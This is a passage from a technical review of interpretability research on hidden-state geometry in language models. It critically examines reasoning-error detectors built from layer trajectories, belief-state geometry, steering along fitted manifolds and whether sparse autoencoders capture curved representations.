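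Subtracting successive states does not always help either. Damirchi and colleagues trained the same LSTM on the hidden states themselves, with the following average accuracy on other datasets:

| Training set | Probe, one state | LSTM, states | LSTM, displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

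The LSTM trained on states did better than the one trained on the differences between them for two of the three training sets, though only marginally for ARC-Easy. Questions in OpenBookQA come with a relevant fact, and Damirchi and colleagues suggest that the LSTM trained on states learned to rely on the fact's wording. Averaged over the three training sets, the two versions are less than 1 point apart. Both beat the probe every time, so the gain from reading many states is better established than the gain from subtracting them.

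Toxicity detection gave similarly mixed results. Damirchi and colleagues trained readers on one collection of toxic text and tested them on another, in which the toxicity is mostly implicit. Readers using displacements did better than readers using states in three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and worse in the fourth, by 1.2 points.

### A score that needs explaining

One result in the transfer experiment looks too good. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9%, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% when given five worked examples. Training an LSTM on another dataset can occasionally work better, for example if the target's own training labels are noisy, but a 12-point advantage is unusual. It could also come from a cue in the format of the questions or a scoring error.

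The paper does not explain the BoolQ result. Its only specific comment on BoolQ is about a different method, which fine-tunes the model and does relatively well there. The BoolQ result also accounts for much of the headline difference. Without it, the LSTM's average on other datasets falls from 79.3% to 76.8% and the probe's rises from 70.5% to 72.6%, so the gap shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Cues of this kind can be strong. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tested picking the shortest answer without using a model. This was correct on 88.8% of TriviaQA items and 95.9% of HaluEval items, as prepared for the study, so it excluded both datasets. It did not test on BoolQ, so the 96.9% remains unconfirmed.

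### Putting some of the state back

The same study tests displacements with a stricter measure, selection accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the right answer scores higher than every wrong one. On ARC-Challenge, a probe on one middle layer selected the right answer for 68.6% of questions, compared with 62.2% for the LSTM on displacements.

The study attributes this to a "state-restoration trade-off". Subtraction can remove misleading details, such as the answer's wording, but also useful information about the state that a layer is updating. The same update might strengthen a true claim in one context and a false one in another. Restoring the full state would bring back both the useful information and the wording.

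The study measures how much information about an answer's wording each reader receives by trying to reconstruct a numerical summary of the text. A regression recovers 8.6% of the variation in the summary from the probe's hidden state, compared with 0.7% from the LSTM's output. A second test checks whether answers with similar representations also have similar wording. Answers with similar hidden states were 2.26 times as similar in wording as random pairs, compared with 1.01 times for answers with similar LSTM outputs.

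This comparison does not isolate the effect of subtraction. The hidden state has 4,096 numbers and was not trained for this task, whereas the LSTM's output has 256 numbers and was trained to recognise correct answers. Such training would tend to discard information about wording whether the LSTM's inputs were displacements or states. The probe reduces the state to a single score, which can hold very little information about wording. A fairer test would apply the same regression to an LSTM trained on states.

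The study's own detector combines three readers:

- The motion reader is the LSTM on displacements.
- The region reader takes the last token's states from six layers, scales each to length 1, and assigns the result to one of 128 learned regions. It passes on only the region.
- The direction reader uses states from the same six layers, also scaled to length 1, for all tokens of the answer. It compresses them but keeps more detail than the region.

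The combination transferred much better than either older method. The table gives the average selection accuracy on datasets that the readers had not trained on:

| Training set | Probe | Displacements | Three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
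| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

Making the motion reader wider did not close the gap, so the benefit of the two added readers comes not just from making the detector larger. The detector also found factual errors without having been trained on any. On three sets of passages in which the wrong versions change a single fact, it selected the right version in 52% to 70% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. But choosing the version to which the language model assigned the highest probability did better on all three sets.

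Most of the improvement may come from static information. In a version of the detector that gives each reader its own score, the direction reader alone selected 73.2% of the right answers on ARC-Challenge, the motion reader 59.4%, and all three together 75.1%. The direction reader also outperformed the motion reader on two of the three other datasets examined this way. The direction reader has about 38,000 parameters, compared with 4.7 million for the motion reader.

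The direction reader receives six layers at once and could compare them, so it is not entirely static. But it doesn't need the sequence of updates that motivated the original method. The depth of the layers matters more. Six layers from the middle third of the network gave an average of 75.6%, while six from the first third gave 63.7%, barely above the 63.1% for displacements alone. The study does not report results for the direction reader trained by itself, which would show how much the motion reader adds.

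### Judging one answer or comparing several

The two papers seem to disagree about ARC-Challenge. Damirchi and colleagues report 82.2% for displacements and 75.3% for the probe, while the follow-up reports lower scores for both, with the probe ahead. The task probably explains part of the difference. Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM appears to judge each answer separately, whereas selection accuracy requires the correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. If a correct answer scores higher than any given wrong answer 85% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it scores higher than all three wrong answers only 61% of the time.

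A stricter task lowers the scores but doesn't necessarily change which reader is better. The order could change if the probe's scores depend heavily on the question. Suppose the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one 2 on one question, while on another they score 1 and 0. Choosing the higher-scoring answer is correct both times. But if we judge each answer separately, calling any score above 1.5 correct, we misjudge two of the four. This problem would affect displacements less if subtraction removes the content of the question, which all its answers share.

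Story Cloze is useful for checking this explanation because each item has only two options, a right and a wrong ending for a short story. The averages over the six training sets that both papers used are:

| Reader | Damirchi and colleagues | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 65% | 86% |
| Displacements | 89% | 89% |

The probe improves by 21 points when it only has to compare two endings, while displacements score the same either way. We would expect this if the probe ranks the endings well but has no threshold that works across stories. The follow-up also trained its detector to rank right answers above wrong ones and chose the probe's layer more carefully, so the scoring may not be the only reason.

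If this explanation is right, displacements are most useful for judging a single answer on its own, for example to flag errors automatically. The follow-up doesn't test that use. When several answers are available, the advantage is smaller and depends on the model. In the follow-up, displacements did better than the probe on Llama-3.1-8B for five of the six training sets. But on Qwen2.5-14B the two scored about the same (68.6% and 68.8%), and on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B displacements scored 2.5 points lower.

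### Two numbers for a chain of thought

The readers described so far evaluate short answers supplied by someone else. Jiang and colleagues study chains of thought that the model writes itself, and reduce each chain to two numbers, "progress" (the end-to-end distance per token) and "stability" (a low average curvature κ). They fit one bell-shaped distribution to the correct chains and another to the incorrect ones, then check which distribution fits a new chain better.

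They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across four models and six datasets, their method had a higher AUROC than every alternative in 21 of 24 cases, but in 11 of those the margin was below 0.01. For example, on MATH with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, it scored 0.749 and a linear probe scored 0.747. Some tests may also have been very small. On the GPQA science questions with Qwen3-4B, the scores of at least four alternatives are exact multiples of 0.04, as they would be with only five correct and five incorrect chains.

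It is still notable that two numbers can match a probe that uses thousands of coordinates. But the two numbers depend on more label information than they seem to, because Jiang and colleagues calculate them in eight dimensions chosen using correctness labels. Without this projection, another measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA and from 0.828 to 0.813 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, so some of the signal is present in the full space.

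Progress may partly reflect a chain's length. If incorrect chains are longer but end equally far from where they began, dividing by the number of tokens lowers their progress. Jiang and colleagues found similar accuracy for problems that require few, several or many steps, but chains within each group can still differ greatly in length. Jiang and colleagues do not list length alone among the methods they compare.

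The method also became less accurate when Jiang and colleagues applied it to a different domain. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by shifting the average of the old task's measurements to match the new task's. This correction requires a sample of texts from the new task, so it can't help with the first unfamiliar question. The improvement suggests that right and wrong chains differ in similar ways across tasks but around different averages, which is also a problem for probes that use a fixed threshold.

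In a preliminary experiment, Jiang and colleagues used the two measures as an additional reward during reinforcement learning. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 44.0% on GSM8K, compared with 39.7% using the standard reward, and one with 1.5 billion scored 71.2%, compared with 67.8%. These results are better evidence that the measures are useful than a correlation would be. To show that geometry was responsible, they would need to compare this reward with a similar one based on a probe or on text length.

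### When should an agent stop and think?

*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the path to decide when a model should reason longer. The paper tests Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on tau-Bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up or change records. Before each turn, it can act immediately or write a chain of thought first.

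Liang and colleagues take one hidden state per conversation turn, at the end of the latest input, and calculate two signals. The first is the cosine of the angle by which the path turns, which they call "temporal curvature" although high values mean a straight path. The second, "variance slope", measures whether the states spread out as the conversation continues. In successful conversations, the path tended to turn less sharply and the states tended to spread out more, though the difference in spread was not statistically significant for the airline conversations.

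They then let each signal trigger extra thinking. The curvature trigger fires when the cosine falls below a threshold such as −0.20, which means a turn of more than about 102 degrees. Success rates, averaged over the two models and two domains, were:

| When the agent thinks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | 34.9% |
| Every turn | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then when variance slope is high | 38.1% |
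| First two turns, then when the path turns sharply | 39.4% |
| First two turns, then when a trained classifier predicts failure | 39.7% |

The headline result is an increase from 24.1% to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% figure uses whichever of the two geometric triggers did better in each of the four settings. About 11 of the 15.5 points come from thinking on the first two turns, before the path has enough states to compute either signal, so geometry can account for at most the remaining 4 or 5 points.

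Liang and colleagues did compare some simpler triggers. One predicted the agent's next action and made it think before actions of a certain kind. For the shop with Qwen3-14B, thinking before looking up information gave 39.3%, almost the same as the 39.7% for sharp turns. For the airline, thinking before replying to the customer worked best, at 37.2%, compared with 38.4% for sharp turns. The geometric trigger has the practical advantage that it doesn't require choosing an action for each domain. But its threshold also differed between settings, from −0.10 to −0.20, and they appear to have chosen it from results on the same tasks.

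They did not test a trigger that fires equally often but at random turns, or one based on the model's uncertainty about its next token. The random trigger is especially important because the variance-slope trigger fires when the slope is high, which is more common in successful conversations. If thinking helped mainly when failure was near, the variance-slope trigger should fire at the wrong times, yet it did nearly as well as the other one. Occasional extra thinking may therefore help almost regardless of when it happens, which a random trigger would test.

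The agent's actions could also explain part of the signal. In the airline domain, three replies in a row made up 23.6% of three-action sequences in failed conversations and 9.1% in successful ones. An agent that keeps replying without using its tools may well produce a different path, but the repeated replies are already visible in the transcript. A simple way to test whether the hidden states add anything would be to compare them with a trigger that fires after three consecutive replies.

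### What does the reader explain?

A classifier trained on paths labels answers as right or wrong but does not explain why they are. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric features their LSTM learns remain implicit. The experiments show, for example, that the middle layers contain more useful information than the early ones, but not what the model computed there or whether it used that information to reach its answer.

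The word "reasoning" also overstates what is in the LSTM's input. In one of Damirchi and colleagues' examples, the question is what happens when a planet rotates faster, and the candidate answer is that its days will become shorter. The text contains no chain of reasoning to check. The LSTM may detect that the model recognises a plausible answer, which is useful but different from detecting a valid argument.

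Jiang and colleagues come closer to an explanation, because they use two measures with a definite meaning and compare them with what the model writes. They labelled parts of each chain as exploration, reflection or certainty. In incorrect chains, 37% of transitions from exploration went back to reflection, against 25% in correct chains, and these returns coincided with the largest changes in curvature. They call this pattern a "hesitation loop". It describes how a failing chain proceeds, but the hesitation may result from an earlier error, and a classifier that reads only the words might detect it equally well.

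To explain what a detector picks up, researchers would have to find the update that changes the detector's output, identify what that update represents, and alter it while the model runs. If the model's answer then changed as predicted, they would have evidence of a mechanism.

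## Does the shape of a belief matter to what the model does?

A shape found in hidden states is more convincing if a theory predicted it, and it affects what the model does only if moving a state off the shape changes the output. Researchers have tested both the prediction and the effect using belief states, which are the probabilities a model's hidden state implies for each possible source of the text it is reading. These probabilities change as the model reads, so they form a token path whose meaning is known.

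### A belief as a point in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from artificial sources whose rules they knew. They explain the idea with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, as in 010011010. An observer who knows this rule but joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the pattern a probability of 1/3. Suppose the observer then reads a 1:

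- The source cannot have been at the fixed 0, so this possibility contributes 0.
- If it was at the fixed 1, a 1 was certain, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The random bit comes next.
- If it was at the random bit, a 1 had a probability of 1/2, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 0 comes next.

The contributions add up to 1/2. Dividing by this total gives a probability of 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the observer reads another 1, it must have been the random bit, so a 0 is certain to follow. The general rule is

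η′ = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, and T(x) is a table with the probability of writing token x and moving from one position to another.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The observer starts in the centre, moves to an edge after seeing the first 1, and reaches a corner after the second.

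For another source, Mess3, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal, a figure whose pattern repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-number final-layer states to the observer's three probabilities. The mapped states closely resembled the fractal. This resemblance emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the map sent every state to the centre of the triangle. The map amounts to three linear probes, so probing and geometry are the same measurement here.

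However, different beliefs about Mess3 also lead to different predictions for the next token. The distances between beliefs in the model matched the distances between these predictions, so the fractal might reflect only what the model had learned to output. The researchers therefore tested a second source, which writes two random bits and then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. This source produces 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map from the combined states of all layers recovered the beliefs. Distances between the recovered beliefs followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the model had kept information about tokens beyond the next one.

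This second result is weaker evidence for the predicted shape. If the 36 beliefs form clusters in general position and the states have at least 35 dimensions, a linear map can move the clusters into any arrangement. A good fit then shows that the model distinguishes the beliefs, but not that it arranges them as the theory predicts. Fitting the map to some of the beliefs and predicting the positions of the others would test the arrangement.

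According to the *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025), the theory allows beliefs about a broader class of sources to occupy convex sets (shapes without dents or holes) more general than the triangle. It still predicts a particular shape for each source. But reading a belief from a model does not show that the model uses it, so researchers have to change the belief and observe the output.

### Guessing where numbers come from

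In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it lists such as "533, 460, 689", drawn at random from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a chosen mean and standard deviation. The model has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so they could compare its predictions for the next number directly with the bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the predictions closely matched the curve.

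The researchers recorded the hidden states at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the states followed a curve. Varying the standard deviation gave a second curve. Both curves lie on a surface with one coordinate for the mean and one for the standard deviation. Adding a movement along one curve to a movement along the other did not give the right position on this surface, so the mean and standard deviation do not behave like independent features that add up.

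A linear probe could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve. A concept can therefore be easy to read with linear probes even if no single direction represents its whole range.

To see how the belief moves, Sarfati and colleagues switched the source's mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their standard deviation first rose and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The hidden states moved from one region to another along a path through states with high uncertainty. When the source switched back and forth several times, later transitions were faster and more direct.

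The researchers compared this with an ideal observer that assumes a single, unchanging source. A hundred numbers after the switch, that observer would predict a mean of only about 336, because it averages over all 1,100 numbers. The model adapted much faster. An observer that allowed for a change of source would also adapt quickly, so the model's speed does not show that it departs from Bayesian reasoning in general.

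The wider predictions are also ambiguous. The model may have inferred a source with a larger standard deviation, or it may have divided probability between two narrow sources. For example, an equal mixture of the old and new sources has a standard deviation of 224, although each source alone has a standard deviation of 100.

### Halfway between 300 and 700

The researchers then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 without changing the standard deviation. The usual method adds half the difference between the average states for 300 and 700. This moved the mean to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Following a curve fitted through the average states for the means in between kept the standard deviation close to 100.

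The failure of the straight route is surprising, because these states come from the last layer, just before the unembedding turns them into scores. A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives the number x a score of

−(x − μ)² / 2σ²

Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives the scores for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation, plus a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. Straight steering would therefore work for perfect bell curves.

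The model's scores must depart from this formula, perhaps for very unlikely numbers. Under the formula, 700 should score 8 below the peak when the mean is 300. If the model's scores never fell more than 5 below the peak, then in the halfway state 300 and 700 would score only 0.5 lower than 500 instead of 2, and the predictions would be much too wide. The need for a curve therefore depends on how this model encodes the distributions and does not follow from the idea of a belief about a mean.

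The two methods also had different targets. The curve passes through the average state for 500, while the straight line heads toward 700 and stops halfway. A straight step to the average state for 500 would end in the same place as the curve. Steering replaces a state and lets the model continue from there, so the state never moves along the path the researcher drew. The experiment is good evidence that the output depends on whether the state lies on the curve, but not that the route matters. The curve's shape becomes useful when researchers have no examples of the target, such as a mean of 525, and must estimate its state from the states for other means.

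An independent researcher repeated the study with the same model and found the same curves, the same response to the switch and the same contrast between the two kinds of steering. Two results about probes were less robust. Sarfati and colleagues report that they could estimate the probe for one mean from the probes for neighbouring means, but the researcher found much weaker agreement, even with the original code. They also report that the probes' directions spread over more dimensions with each layer until the last, where they spread over fewer. This final drop disappeared when the researcher fitted the probes with a different method. Neither difference affects steering along the curve of average states, which does not use probes.

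### Steering through the week

Sarfati and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that sells a platform for examining and modifying models. In *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), Goodfire claims that curved steering is cleaner and more targeted than straight steering, and it has a commercial interest in that claim. The main evidence is in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026).

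They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as finding the day four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states in layer 28 of 32 over all problems with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages and steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line.

Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle some of it went to words that are not weekdays.

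To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers averaged the model's ordinary output probabilities for each answer and fitted a second curve through these averages. They compared each steered output p with the nearest point q on this curve. The overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. They added up −ln(overlap) over the 50 steps, so a lower total means more natural outputs. The typical overlap is e^(−total/50).

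| Task | Total, curved | Total, straight | Typical overlap, curved | Typical overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90.1% | 76.4% |

The total for straight steering is about 2.8 times as high on average, but for weekdays and months its outputs are usually still close to natural ones. The worst outputs probably occur only in a few steps near the middle, where the probability jumps.

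Another difference is that straight steering replaces the whole state, while curved steering changes only the 64 directions in which the states vary most and keeps the rest from the prompt. This could favour curved steering, but it cannot explain much of its advantage on weekdays and letters. Those tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts, so their states differ along at most 48 and 47 directions, and curved steering can change all of them. Its advantage in these two tasks is about as large as in the others.

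A greater difficulty is that the curve is constructed to pass through the average state for every intermediate answer. Between Monday and Friday, it passes through states that the model normally has when the answer is Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The outputs at those points should be natural whatever the shape of the path between them. A useful control would connect the same averages with straight segments. If that worked equally well, the order of the averages would matter, but the smooth curve would not.

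The smooth transitions may also depend on the layer, since Gupta and colleagues found abrupt transitions when they steered around the weekday circle in an early layer of the same model. In layer 28, the answer is almost complete and few layers remain to shift an intermediate state towards one day, so a mixture of the states for Monday and Tuesday can produce a mixture of the two answers.

### Do states and outputs have the same shape?

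Wurgaft and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the curve of states and the curve of outputs have nearly the same geometry. They measured the distance between pairs of answers along each curve and correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When they used straight-line distances between the states instead, it fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls the correspondence striking because the two shapes did not have to match.

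For letters and ages, however, the high correlation follows largely from the method, because the researchers supplied the order themselves. Suppose we place the letters at random in a space of many dimensions and draw a line through them in alphabetical order. Neighbouring letters will all be about equally far apart, so the distance from C to Q along the line will be about 14 steps. If the outputs are also evenly spaced in alphabetical order, the two sets of distances will correlate almost perfectly, even though the letters' positions are random. The match for weekdays and months is better evidence, because the researchers recovered their order from the states.

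They also tested the connection in reverse, by choosing a series of natural outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and did not use the curve of states. The states it found followed that curve fairly well for weekdays, months and letters (R² of 0.75 to 0.78, against 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line) and less well for ages (0.47 against 0.24). This supports the claim that natural outputs come from states near the curve. But the comparison ignores deviations in directions where the curve barely extends, so the agreement in the full space may be lower.

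The method also worked for a two-dimensional shape. As in the grid experiment on straightening, the model learned a grid of unrelated words, here 5 × 5, from a long random walk. Moving a state along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted position horizontally but hardly at all vertically, and moving it along the other did the reverse.

The last test used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Straight steering gave blurred cars, while curved steering moved the car smoothly. The frames are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between states and behaviour, which means little here because the researchers calculated the "behaviour" from the distances between hidden states.

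### The path of a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied a less orderly subject, the emotions in short stories. After each sentence, they prompted Llama-3.1-8B to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In a separate run without the rating prompts, they recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Linear probes on these states predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the model tracks emotion even when it isn't prompted for ratings.

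The researchers used UMAP to plot the ratings and the states in two dimensions. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures and rescues them. The story's path runs from a happy region to a sad one and back. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes such paths as trajectories along a manifold of emotions.

Because UMAP distorts the data, the plot does not establish that the states lie on such a surface, and neither does fitting a surface to them afterwards. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the plot to the sentences with the most extreme ratings for each emotion, which encourages separate regions. A fairly smooth path is also unsurprising, since each new sentence adds only a little to the text.

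Distances between the six emotions were similar in the plots of ratings and of states (correlation 0.92). But the correlation was still 0.71 for six arbitrary concepts, which the researchers chose expecting them to have no common structure. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the method, which uses the same sentences for both plots.

The arrangement of the emotions also resembled a map based on human judgements, with one axis for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and one for arousal (how intense it is). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a less reliable arousal axis in two other models. Its correlation with arousal was at most 0.21 for one collection of stories and at least 0.43 for another. The valence axis was much stronger, with peak correlations of about 0.76 to 0.83.

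Bigelow and colleagues intervened only along straight lines, so their experiment does not test whether the model uses a curved surface. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and such side effects were generally larger for emotions that were close together in the plot. These results are evidence that the directions affect the ratings, but overlapping feature directions for sadness and anger would produce the same side effects.

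### Shapes that researchers already knew

Nearly all of these shapes belong to concepts with a known order, such as weekdays, ages and means. Researchers can fit a smooth curve through the average states for any ordered list, so finding one is weak evidence about how common such curves are. It is even weaker evidence about concepts such as honesty, for which nobody knows the right coordinates.

Shai and colleagues' fractal is a partial answer to this objection, because it comes from an artificial source and matches no familiar human concept. The grid of unrelated words is another. But in both cases, the researchers knew the structure before they looked for it.

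Sarfati and colleagues accept that their results are limited to numbers and that continuous coordinates are harder to find in language. But they argue that similar approaches might work for language, because researchers in other fields have found such coordinates for things as intangible as stories and animal behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues say they chose simple concepts because the expected geometry appears directly in the answers. They leave refusal, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and persuasion for future work, and add that a single curve or surface may not describe these properly.

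Even with familiar concepts, researchers could test whether the curve predicts states that they didn't use to fit it. For example, they could fit it to the even ages and check whether the state it predicts for 37 makes the model answer "37" more reliably than the midpoint between the states for 36 and 38 does.

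## Can features be made to capture shape and time?

A standard SAE describes each hidden state as a sum of directions and processes one token at a time. Features can be studied without either restriction. Some researchers have looked for features that are curves or surfaces, and others have trained SAEs that take neighbouring tokens into account. If these methods work well enough, a list of features will also describe the shape of a representation's path, and much of the difference between studying features and studying geometry will disappear.

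### Circles from groups of directions

Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by grouping SAE directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilding the hidden states from one group at a time, and examining the results with PCA. Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues defined a two-dimensional feature more strictly, requiring that no rotation of the axes split the shape into two independent coordinates. A circle of radius 1 meets this requirement because a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. The definition also excludes mixtures of simpler shapes, such as two lines with every state on one or the other.

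Grouping features by similarity works only if the features of one shape point in similar directions. Seven features spaced evenly around a circle each have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, so a chain of neighbours can link them all. But an SAE could also describe the circle using two perpendicular directions as axes. Grouping by similarity would not link these, because their cosine is zero.

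### Three ways to cover a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis by replacing each concept's direction with a manifold. A hidden state is then a sum of points on a few curves or surfaces. An SAE has only directions, but it can rebuild these points in three ways:

- In compact capture, the same small group of features covers the whole manifold, and their strengths act as coordinates.
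- In shattering, each feature covers its own small region, and different regions have almost no features in common.
- In dilution, many features cover overlapping regions, and no small group is enough for the whole manifold.

Because an SAE sets negative strengths to zero, combining two directions can produce only the points between them. A full circle around zero therefore needs at least three directions, such as three spaced 120 degrees apart, even though the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane.

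To see when each case occurs, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. They varied how many features the SAE could use for each state. The SAE shattered the shapes when it could use very few features, came closest to compact capture with about four, and diluted the shapes with more. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, places dilution between shattering and capture, but in this experiment dilution appeared when the SAE could use more features than capture needed.

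They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, allowing 64, 128 or 256 active features per token. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more features than the manifold has dimensions, so these SAEs dilute the shapes. On the temperature curve, a feature automatically labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end, and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

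The features for years fit this picture of local regions less well. In most of the SAEs, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. A feature for 1903, 1913 and 1923 covers scattered points on the curve of years. Ten features for digits and ten for decades can identify a hundred years, so this may be an efficient two-part code rather than a broken description of one curve.

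Bhalla and colleagues also use curved shapes to explain several known weaknesses of SAEs. Two training runs may find different features because they divide the same curve in different places. Steering with one feature may fail because it pushes the state off the curve, which fits the results on steering along manifolds. These explanations are plausible but need a direct test. If the first is right, features that belong to a curve should differ between runs more than other features do.

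### Finding the groups without labels

Since the fragments of a manifold are spread over many features, researchers need a way to put them back together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active at a token and to −1 if it is not, and fit the probability of each pattern of activity:

P(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

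hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j, after taking all the others into account. For two features with h = 0, a J of 0.5 makes them e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to agree (both active or both inactive) as to disagree, and a J of −0.5 makes them e times as likely to disagree as to agree.

Features that capture a manifold together should have positive links, while features that divide it into regions should exclude one another and have negative links. The method therefore groups features with strong links of either sign.

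Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active when another is, separated the three groups more clearly than the other three measures, which included the cosine similarity between directions that Engels and colleagues used. But nine features are a small test, and because the simpler measure also worked well, it is unclear how much the Ising model adds.

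The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole SAE. It also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which represents measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This partly answers the worry that researchers find only the shapes they already expect. However, a strong negative link can also connect categories that exclude each other. For example, French and German features are rarely active at the same token, but they need not lie on a shared curve. The next step would be to steer along the new manifold and check whether the model expresses more or less uncertainty.

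Bhalla and colleagues displayed manifolds best by projecting the original hidden states onto the directions in a group of features, so the features supplied only the directions and the shape came from the hidden states. They describe this kind of repair after training as a workaround. Goodfire is developing methods for finding manifolds from the start. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes one whose features are small subspaces. In an image model, the method's feature for rabbits has a few dimensions, with ears in one place and faces in another.

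### Where should the line break?

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) compares features and geometry on one task, predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Claude 3.5 Haiku receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains.

The researchers found a family of features, each active over a range of character counts. As a line gets longer, one feature fades and the next becomes active. Together the features cover a curve in the space of hidden states, and a state's position on the curve gives the count. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that respond to particular locations.

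The model also represents the line width, and attention heads twist the curve of counts relative to it. A simplified example shows why this is useful. Suppose a count c lies on a circle at angle 2πc/100, and a width w lies on a matching circle at 2πw/100. If a head rotates the first circle by five characters and takes the dot product with the second, the result is

cos( 2π(c + 5 − w)/100 )

This is largest when c = w − 5, five characters before the edge. The same rotation works for every line width.

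The same operation can be described with features, as a table of how strongly each pair interacts. The feature for 40 characters has to interact strongly with the one for a width of 45, the feature for 50 with the one for 55, and so on. Ten count features and ten width features make a table of 100 entries. The table is correct, but describing the operation as a rotation reduces all 100 entries to one number, the size of the shift.

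The model then has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities along roughly perpendicular directions. If the quantities are plotted as the axes of a plane, the line where they are equal separates words that fit from words that don't, so a linear readout can distinguish them.

The feature description is still useful alongside the curve because it identifies which features are active at a particular token. Researchers can trace a prediction back through those features without first guessing that the model counts characters. The geometric description becomes simpler only once someone recognises that the character count orders the features. The researchers' account is based on more than the curve's appearance, since they also intervened on the model and found character sequences that disrupt its counting.

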